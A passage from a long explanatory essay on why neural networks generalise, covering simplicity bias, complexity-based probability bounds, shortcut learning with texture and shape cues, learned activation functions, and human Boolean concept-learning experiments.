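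The frequent functions were also the simple ones. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which belongs to the same family as common file-compression methods and gives low scores to strings that repeat themselves. The probability P(f) of a function f stayed under a ceiling that falls exponentially with this approximate complexity, K̃(f):

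P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function. For this network, the estimates are about 0.38 for a and about zero for b, so ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about 14.

The bound adapts the coding theorem of Solomonoff and Levin, which says that a general-purpose computer fed with random bits produces an output x with probability roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. A network of fixed size is not a general-purpose computer, but Dingle and colleagues had derived a weaker version for other maps from inputs to outputs. An output with probability P can have a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, and anyone who knows the map can work out which codeword belongs to which output. A description of the map followed by the codeword therefore describes the output. If the map is easy to describe,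 every probable output must have a short description, so an output with no short description must be improbable.

This argument gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. For example, the bound allows a network to almost never compute parity, although parity has a one-line definition. Valle Pérez and colleagues also concede that the bound is not fully rigorous when a practical measure replaces Kolmogorov complexity on short strings. The case for it is mainly empirical. They found the same pattern with other complexity measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. These measures are standard and nobody designed them around neural networks, which helps address Sterkenburg's warning that almost any prior is a simplicity prior in some language.

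They then trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors on the other half. Its advantage shrank as the target grew more complex and disappeared near the maximum complexity.

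### Weakening the bias

A network that favours simple functions may generalise well for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it, which earlier researchers had no good way to do. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to weaken the bias.

Mingard and colleagues used networks in which each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped curve, to its summed input. If the random weights of a deep tanh network have a wide enough spread, the network enters a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the network tends to compute more irregular functions. Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, with weights drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1 and 8.

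Even at a standard deviation of 8, the bias towards simplicity is strong, with the simplest functions an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions can still be more likely in total. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so the network is about equally likely to compute functions at every level of complexity. At 8, the probability falls too slowly to offset this growth, and random weights mostly give complex functions.

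A small shortfall can produce this effect. Suppose each extra bit doubles the number of functions but multiplies the probability of each one by 0.6 instead of 0.5. Their total probability then grows by a fifth with each bit. Functions that are 50 bits more complex are together about 9,000 times as probable as the simpler ones, although each is far less probable than any one of the simpler functions.

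Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings for each target function. They stopped when a network got all 64 right and then tested it on the rest. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, but on simple targets the network with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the strongly biased network typically learned simpler ones.

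In another test they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when this limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion, as the counting argument behind the Occam bound predicts. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it almost never produced complex functions even though it could have. In 10,000 samples it produced no solution much above a complexity of 70, and the weakly biased network produced none much below 70.

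The most impressive part of the study is a prediction of what trained networks will learn, using a prior measured on untrained ones. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of matching m training examples. With 64 examples, this formula gives a function with five wrong answers out of 128 about an 8% chance, and a function with 32 wrong answers a chance of one in a hundred million. Bayes' rule then suggests that the probability of learning a function of complexity K is proportional to

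P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with that complexity. The average runs over the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors, since these dominate the sum.

Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with what networks learned from 1,000 random starts and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both strengths of bias. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. The architecture's prior and the data were therefore enough to predict roughly how complex the learned function would be, without any model of the training process.

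Widening the spread of the starting weights changes the course of training as well as the prior, so the drop in performance alone does not show that the weaker prior caused it. But this prediction contains no information about training and still reproduces the difference between the two networks, which is some evidence that the prior is responsible.

However, the prior alone can't explain how well networks generalise. For ReLU, a common alternative to tanh that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the prior hardly depends on the spread of the weights. If only the prior mattered, ReLU networks should generalise equally well at every spread. According to the journal's published *Peer Review File* for the study, as the spread increases, they continue to perform well when trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classification, but generalise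 worse when trained to minimise squared error.

### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer rejected the study twice. The reviewer wrote that a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units was an "extremely unrealistic" setting, and that an honest title would have been limited to whether networks of that size show signs of an Occam's razor. The reviewer also thought the results on images were too preliminary to support a general claim.

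In the *Peer Review File*, Mingard and colleagues reply that they chose a small system deliberately, as physicists do when they study magnetism with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that omits most details of real materials. Their network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions, and 2⁶⁴ of them fit any 64 examples, so it has ample capacity to overfit. Calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. The reviewer still recommended rejection after reading these arguments, and Mingard and colleagues then added a test with 128 inputs instead of seven. In that test, an ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly wider spread of weights did not generalise at all.

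These replies deal well with the size of the network but less well with other kinds of data. The study included fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors. For the digits, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank when the experimenters made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or a half of the labels. But these systems were too big for the Bayesian prediction, the test that made the small system convincing, so the image results show only that the same pattern appears. Mingard and colleagues themselves attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that come from training and go beyond simplicity.

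Another reviewer had a more technical doubt, because infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older and better understood family of learners, and kernel theory already gives a formula for their errors. A kernel method learns quickly if it can build the target from a few of the patterns the kernel favours most. Mingard and colleagues answered that the formula gives the size of the error but doesn't explain why real tasks should match the patterns a kernel favours. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication.

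### Does training matter?

People usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. Its stochastic version, SGD, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Nobody trains a real network by drawing random weights until one setting fits, so training may have a bias of its own that matters more than the prior.

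One test is to compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, but two studies that did this disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the networks fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a method from physics to estimate how common different solutions are. In many of their models, typical solutions generalised at least as well as trained networks.

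In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks of 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, with each parameter restricted to two values, on images of digits and clothing. Almost no random setting of the parameters fits hundreds of examples, so they used a random walk that steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. The walk reaches rare settings often enough to estimate how many there are. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images.

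If this trend continues, generalisation depends mostly on the architecture's prior when data are plentiful, and the bias of training matters mainly when data are scarce. But 600 images is still very few by modern standards, and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

### Simple functions first

In 2019 Kalimeris and colleagues reported that networks trained by SGD learn simpler functions first and more complex ones later. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises this as a network first learning what a linear model could do and retaining it to the end of training. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) cites later studies that extended the idea to the statistical patterns in data and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

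Mathematicians can explain the order exactly in a simple case. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another, with no nonlinear function such as tanh in between. The relation it has to learn breaks up into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength σ. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that if the starting weights are tiny, the network learns one mode at a time, strongest first. When time is suitably rescaled, a mode of strength σ appears at time 1/(2σ), so a mode of strength 5 appears at time 0.1, one of strength 1 at time 0.5, and one of strength 0.1 at time 5.

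Between these moments the network seems to stop learning. Its predictions use only the modes it has learned so far, and its weights are near a saddle point, where the error is flat in every direction although lower errors exist elsewhere. Meanwhile the next mode grows from almost nothing until it is large enough to affect the predictions. A graph of the error over time therefore looks like a staircase, with long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network's function becomes more complex at each drop.

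Researchers have seen similar staircases in other networks, but the theory covers few of them. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer non-linear networks on particular kinds of data, and calls the whole course of training in deeper networks an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, says nobody has fully established how these dynamics relate to how components of realistic transformers specialise.

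The order of learning affects the final function only if the network stops changing once a simple function fits. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to stop at that point, because little remains to change the weights once the errors are gone. If some labels are random, errors remain after the network has found the real pattern, and it goes on to memorise the random labels. This fits another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where networks trained on a mixture of true and random labels fitted all of them, but still did better than chance on new images until almost every label was random. Networks do not always learn the simple function first. In grokking, they learn the general rule after memorising the training data.

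### Small weights and short programs

Practitioners often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It often improves generalisation and can cause grokking after a network has memorised its data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers an explanation by proving that, for a certain kind of network, having small weights amounts to having a short description.

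The theorem concerns the weight norm, which here means the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a fixed power p (with p = 2, it is the sum of their squares). Suppose each weight must be a whole multiple of some small step δ. Then, for a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f),

smallest weight norm that computes f ÷ δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

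The first half of the proof shows that a complex function needs many non-zero weights. Every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few of them. We can describe a network with N non-zero weights by listing the position of each, using about log₂ N bits, and its value, using a few more. The whole list takes roughly N log₂ N bits, so a function with a longer minimum description needs more non-zero weights. In the second half, Musat shows how to store any program in the choice of which weights are zero, with nearly log₂ N bits for each non-zero weight, and adds a small circuit that reads and runs the program.

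For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. However, the formula describes a limit, and real networks may be far from it. At a million bits, the storage scheme in the proof needs about 375,000 non-zero weights, more than seven times as many.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The network must be looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly with a memory that grows as it runs, so that it can carry out any program. Most networks in use have a fixed number of layers. The strength of the weight decay must also suit the complexity of the task. Finally, the result concerns only the solution with the lowest combined penalty for errors and large weights, and Musat does not show that training finds it.

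Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason for caution. Without random cropping, removing weight decay lowered Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.0% to 85.8%, so weight decay explains very little of that network's success. Musat points out that other features of training, such as its randomness and the starting weights, can also favour small weights. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, many linear models fit the data, but SGD always converges to one with a small norm, even though the training objective doesn't penalise large weights.

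Musat's own analysis suggests that the theorem does not confirm what Valle Pérez and Mingard found with random weights. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. So in this setting small weights mean short programs, but random weights don't obviously make short programs more likely. Musat calls these findings preliminary and leaves part of the first case open.

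### Simple classes and simple models

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that even if neural networks favour simple functions, this would not yet explain why they generalise. They study "benign interpolation", where a learner fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data.

Classical theorems, such as those based on VC dimension, connect generalisation with the simplicity of a class of models, where a simple class is one that can't fit arbitrary labels. A class of only a few rules is simple in this sense even if each rule is extremely complicated. Conversely, the curves y = sin(ax) are easy to describe, with only one adjustable number, but the class has infinite VC dimension, so theorems based on VC dimension don't guarantee that a model from it will generalise.

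The random-label experiment shows that this theory doesn't cover large networks, since they can fit almost anything. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a more general reason. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, so that even the best possible rule disagrees with a tenth of them. A network that matches every training label then has a training error of zero but a true error of at least 10%. More data can't close that gap, so no theorem can guarantee that it will close.

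Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Researchers choose a property such as small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, show that networks are biased towards functions that have it, and call this bias a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property of an individual model to generalisation in the way that the classical theorem does for classes. They doubt that one could exist, because the simplicity of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it. They think that calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

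The obvious counterexamples are bounds that do apply to individual models, such as the Occam bound. Mingard and colleagues use a relative of it, which limits a network's expected error in terms of its Bayesian evidence, here the probability P(S) that random weights match the whole training set S. Leaving out small terms, it says that

expected error ≤ ln(1/P(S)) / m,

where m is the number of training examples. If one random setting in a million matches 64 labels, the expected error is at most about 22%. If the labels are coin flips, a random setting matches all 64 with an average probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, and the limit is then 69%, which is worse than guessing. So this bound, unlike one based on VC dimension, can distinguish real labels from random ones.

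Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are tight only when the prior suits the data, and that no theorem guarantees it will. This is correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because in small systems we can check whether the prior suits the data by estimating P(S) from the training set. The bound doesn't explain why P(S) should be high for the problems people care about.

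The experiments on seven-bit functions support the same reading. They show that the networks have the bias, by a measure not chosen to suit them, and that weakening it makes generalisation worse when the target is simple. On the most complex targets even the strongly biased network failed, as we should expect if the bias is an assumption about the data that can be false. To apply the result to photographs or language, we must also assume that those problems have simple solutions by the network's standards. The compressibility of real datasets is some evidence for this, but data that compresses well under one method may not match every network's bias.

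The lack of a theorem does not refute the simplicity account, since an explanation can rest on an empirical premise, but it does limit how far we can extend the account without checking. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still describes the link between simplicity and generalisation as a conjecture, and notes that it is hard to define a meaningful measure of simplicity for an arbitrary function with many inputs. Nobody can repeat the seven-bit experiment on a large network without a measure that works at that scale.

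Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to supply the missing premise, without endorsing any of them. The first is that the world is simple, which they find too strong to believe as a general claim. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to give up on a universal principle and study the structure of each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward do this for photographs, whose statistics follow regular patterns across different scales, and argue that deep networks are well suited to finding these patterns.

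The third approach fits the evidence best. According to *Sometimes less is more*, researchers have built networks with special activation functions that favour complex functions, so the usual bias towards simplicity comes from particular designs and is not inevitable. A design that suits photographs may suit another kind of data badly. Even where the intended function is simple, a simpler, unintended one may also fit the training examples.

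## When does a preference for simplicity make a network generalise wrongly?

A shortcut is an easy rule that fits the training data but fails where the intended rule would succeed. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A network can do this almost perfectly by colour alone, failing only on polar bears. Some such errors occur because the preference for simplicity is too strong for the task, and others because the rules that are simple for the network are not the ones its users find simple.

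### A digit stacked on a truck

Shah and colleagues made 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Given only the photographs, GoogLeNet classified 95.4% of them correctly, which shows that it could learn the harder cue.

Shuffling one half at a time among the test images showed which half a trained network was using. Shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect on the outputs of four standard networks, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained this way will confidently call a truck a car if there is a 0 above it.

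The same thing happened with artificial data, where Shah and colleagues could define simplicity exactly. Each example was a list of numbers. One number was negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. On each of the other numbers, the two classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. When a network was given one single-cut-off number and 249 banded ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly on its own, it ignored all the banded numbers.

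They then made the simple number less reliable. It carried no information for a tenth of the examples, so the best rule that used it alone was right 95% of the time, while the banded numbers still predicted every label correctly. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Without the simple number, the same networks learned the bands and scored 100%. So a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when new examples come from the same source as the old ones. The networks also matched at least 98% of the training labels, so they must have memorised many of the examples where the simple number was uninformative, even though a rule about bands would have classified them all correctly.

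Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did not get the networks to use the banded numbers. Simplicity bias can also do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can put one group at a disadvantage, even in balanced data, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

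### When is a complex feature worth its bits?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code from the minimum description length principle to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. The cost of a candidate rule p is

total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is again the length of the rule, and the data to be encoded are now the training labels y, given their inputs x. For N examples, this comes on average to L(p) plus N times the rule's mean cost per label. The learner pays for the rule once but for its errors on every example, so with enough data an expensive rule can pay for itself.

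In one set of experiments, a network has to classify handwritten digits as below five or as five and above. In one version, a digit's shape always predicts the right answer, while its colour does so 75% of the time. Given only the colour, encoding each label takes 0.81 bits on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and a rule for reading digits takes 2,000.

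| Training examples | Total for colour rule | Total for digit rule | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 426 bits | 2,000 bits | Colour |
| 2,000 | 1,643 bits | 2,000 bits | Colour |
| 3,000 | 2,454 bits | 2,000 bits | Digit |
| 10,000 | 8,133 bits | 2,000 bits | Digit |

The totals are equal at about 2,440 examples. A more accurate shortcut lasts longer. If colour were right 90% of the time, each label would take 0.47 bits and the totals would be equal at about 4,220 examples.

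Marty and colleagues estimated description lengths from how fast networks learn. They trained networks on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did. A rule counts as short if a network needs few examples to learn it. Simplicity therefore depends on the kind of network, but the theory can be tested by checking whether the learning curves for each feature alone predict which feature a network uses when both are present.

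The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns to memorise. The main discrepancy was that the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, while the ideal compressor switches all at once. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the theory considers only rules that use separate features, so it has not been tested on ordinary photographs, where cues overlap.

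The bias helps in another version of the task. Here the digit's shape gives the right label only 85% of the time, and the images come from two sources. In one source red means "five or more", and in the other it means "under five", so colour alone is useless. But a column of 32 pixels at the edge of each image contains one of 50 patterns unique to its source. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can use them to identify the source, interpret the colour and always give the right label.

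The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the patterns when they had more, though the patterns would not help on images from a third source. Each label takes 0.61 bits to encode under the digit rule, so if the pattern rule took 5,000 more bits to describe, the networks would switch at about 8,200 examples. More data therefore stops networks from relying on a simple but unreliable shortcut, but it can make them depend on complex cues that are specific to the training set.

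This account also explains the stacked images. If digit and vehicle both predict the label perfectly, using the vehicle never saves any bits, so no number of such images will make a network use it. Relying on the unreliable number in the artificial data, by contrast, adds a tenth of a bit per example, so the network should eventually switch to the bands. But learning the bands may add about a bit per example until the network has mastered them. Making up for those bits could then take ten times as much data as learning the bands alone, which may be why the networks never switched.

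### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about shortcuts in photographs is that networks recognise objects by texture, while people go by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

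A network can often classify ImageNet images by texture alone. A modified network that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how they fit together, still ranked the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless as a cue. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias to 81%.

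Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that texture is not simpler than shape for a network. When they trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in ambiguous images, the networks learned shape at least as easily. Much of the texture bias came from how researchers prepare the training images. They usually crop each photograph at random, which often cuts off an object's outline. With larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also gets shape-based recognition by changing what networks see in training.

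Later researchers have criticised the score itself. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model can score highly by getting a few shapes right, even if its other answers are nonsense. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that texture covers the background of the altered images as well as the object, which favours texture in networks. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons that show outlines, which may have favoured shape.

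Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They disrupted local shape (the form of an object's parts) by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
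|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 76% | 95% |

The older ResNet-50's performance drops much more when images lose local shape than when they lose texture, so "texture bias" was probably the wrong name for its weakness. CLIP is close to people on both measures.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a new test that presents shape and texture in separate images. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which means no preference. Every tested version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large image models, significantly prefers shape on the new test. These models either process only images or match images with text, so the results don't show how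 general-purpose chat models would score.

Relying on shape isn't always right, either. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depend more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depend more on texture. A field has no characteristic outline, so it makes sense to recognise one from above by its texture.

### Networks with a different bias

If the usual simplicity bias doesn't suit a task, one remedy is to build a network with a different bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias by drawing random weights for many network designs. As in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, larger weights led to more complex functions with tanh activations but not with ReLU. Larger weights also led to more complex functions with sine activations. Designers can therefore adjust the complexity a network is biased towards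 by multiplying the input to an activation function such as tanh by a constant.

One experiment tested the dial on a task where the network must output whether the sum of some whole numbers, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training examples and failed on new ones. Some of the other networks solved all three versions once the dial was set high enough.

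When a digit and a band of colour in the same image both predicted the label, networks with a low bias towards complexity relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit was greatest at a medium bias and fell again at higher levels. Avoiding a shortcut therefore requires a bias that matches the intended rule, and a general preference for complexity would go past that point.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning a network's activation function. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts the function's curve to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. For image classification, the search produced curves much like those already in common use, with little or no gain in accuracy, but the gains were larger on other tasks.

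| Task | ReLU | Learned activation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the class number of clothing images | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Predicting the digit in photographs of house numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, average | 19.9% | 61.5% |

In the first two rows, the network had to output the class as a point on a scale instead of choosing among ten options, so its output had to jump between values unrelated to how similar the images look. Networks that computed more complex functions did better. On modular addition, the learned function made training about ten times faster and essentially removed grokking. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, learned functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset.

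These gains do not carry over to every task. The function learned for house numbers reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%, with the digits again treated as points on a scale. Learned functions also only partly protected networks from shortcuts. On collages of digits and photographs, they could steer a network towards the photographs, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

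### Can simplicity be the whole bias?

Generalisation depends heavily on the choice of network and the preparation of training images. This is an obvious objection to explaining generalisation by simplicity, because these choices should matter much less if every network had the same general preference for short descriptions.

The compression account can explain the effect of training images. Random crops often remove an object's outline, so the outline predicts the label less well. A learner with the same prior would then rely more on texture. We should therefore expect Hermann and colleagues' results on this account, and they are not evidence that simplicity is unimportant.

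Differences between networks are harder to explain away. One reply is that each design has its own description language, but Teney and colleagues' results show that the choice of language matters a great deal on some real datasets. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining also changes which rules are simple for a network, because features it has already learned become easier to use. This may partly explain why CLIP resembles people. If what counts as simple depends on each network's design and history, saying that a network prefers simple rules predicts little until somebody has measured which rules are simple for it.

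A single measure of complexity also doesn't fully capture a network's bias. In the 2024 experiments, some activation functions failed on the remainder task at every setting of the dial. In the 2025 experiments, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies on house numbers at the same level of complexity. Simplicity is an important part of the bias, but two networks can prefer equally simple functions and still generalise differently.

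### Too strong, or differently measured?

A network's preference for simplicity is too strong when it keeps to a simple rule even though the training data favour a complex one. Shah and colleagues' case of the unreliable number is the clearest candidate, but an ideal compressor might also have needed more data before switching to the complex rule. Another candidate is predicting class numbers from images, where accuracy rose with complexity. More data can help in the first case, and a weaker bias can help in the second.

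The failure on the remainder task looks similar but has a different cause. Like parity, the task has a short rule whose answer keeps flipping, while ReLU networks favour functions that change slowly. The network fails because its measure of simplicity differs from ours, and a stronger preference for short programs would have helped. Texture bias turned out to come mostly from the training images, although it had seemed to be another case of this difference.

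The digit above the truck fits neither description. A weaker preference for simplicity would not make the network classify by the truck instead, and a person sorting those images would probably go by the digit as well. The digit is a shortcut only if the designer wanted a vehicle detector. The 50,000 images don't show that this was the goal, but adding some training images with a 0 above a truck would.

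## Do people prefer simple hypotheses, and simple by what measure?

Chater and Vitányi (2003) propose in *Simplicity* that much of human thought is a search for the shortest description of the information that reaches us, an idea that goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach. On this view, seeing, learning a language and working out causes are all ways of finding patterns in data, and the mind should choose the pattern that fits the data and gives the shortest code. Experiments support the weaker claim that people tend to learn short rules more easily and to prefer them. However, which rules are short depends on the mental operations we assume people have, and a preference for short rules is hard to tell apart from a preference for easy ones.

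In vision, people see a line as straight even though it could be an irregular curve viewed from exactly the right angle. Similarly, they see a small ellipse as facing them, even though it could be a much longer ellipse tilted steeply away. Both are ellipses, so neither shape is more complicated, but the tilted one produces the same image only at a precise angle, which takes more bits to state. If only one tilt in a thousand would work, for instance, stating it takes about ten bits.

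Chater and Vitányi point out two obstacles to testing the proposal. The length of a pattern's description depends on how the mind represents its input, which psychologists disagree about. And people might prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it. Any experiment therefore also tests assumptions about representation and search, so results are easiest to interpret when the stimuli are simple enough to need few assumptions.

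### Six types of category

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied categories of objects that differ in three yes-or-no features, such as black or white, round or square, and large or small. Three features make eight objects, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them as members of a category. Many of the 70 have the same structure and differ only in the roles of the features, as "the black ones" and "the large ones" do. Counting these as one type leaves six types. In the table, each object is a string of three digits, one for each feature.

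| Type | Members | Formula length (Feldman) | Shortest possible length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

People found type I, which depends on a single feature, the easiest to learn, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Type VI is the parity rule, under which an object belongs if it has an even number of 1s.

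Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained this order by the length of the shortest logical formula for each category, counted as the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Let a, b and c mean that the first, second or third digit is 1, and a′, b′ and c′ that it is 0. The longest way to describe a category is to list its members. For type I, the list is

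a′b′c′ or a′b′c or a′bc′ or a′bc,

which mentions features 12 times. The first two members differ only in the third digit, so a′b′ covers both, and a′b covers the other two in the same way. These now differ only in the second digit, so a′ alone is enough, and the length is 1. For type II, the list is

a′b′c′ or a′b′c or abc′ or abc.

Dropping the third digit leaves "a′b′ or ab", with a length of 4. This formula can't be shortened, because membership depends on whether the first two digits match, and neither digit is informative on its own. Feldman's lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches their order of difficulty.

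Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members, on 215 people. Each category was a species of "amoeba" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. People saw all the examples and non-examples on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People were also more accurate when the smaller group, rather than the larger one, was labelled the species.

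This second effect may explain an old finding that people learn "black and round" more easily than "black or round". With two features there are four kinds of object, of which "black and round" picks out one and "black or round" picks out three. Both rules split the four kinds into one and three, so Feldman counts them as the same type with the labels reversed.

Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, reported that some of Feldman's formulas can be shortened, and that with the corrected lengths the theory no longer predicts the order of the six types. For example, the members of type III are the objects whose first and third digits are 0, together with those whose second digit is 0 and third is 1. That formula, which Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) give in *A Rational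 Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, mentions features only four times, so type III should be as easy as type II, but people find it harder.

Average sensitivity, the average number of features that would change an object's category if flipped, does no better. It predicts that type II is harder than types III and IV. But Goodman and colleagues note that people do find type II harder than types III, IV and V when the features are hard to perceive separately, and that rhesus monkeys show the same reversal of the usual order. These results are closer to what sensitivity predicts. Which measure works best may therefore depend on whether a learner can attend only to the relevant features.

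Feldman's participants saw every amoeba before the test, so they never had to choose between two rules that fitted what they had seen. The results show that categories with short formulas are easier to learn and remember, but they don't directly show an inductive bias, which concerns how people judge cases that the examples leave open.

### A grammar that generates rules

Goodman and colleagues turned formula length into a prior for predicting new cases. They start from the language of thought, the hypothesis that people build concepts from basic operations in a mental code. They model this code as a grammar that generates rules through random choices. A rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". After each item, the grammar either adds another or stops. For each condition, it picks a feature and its required value.

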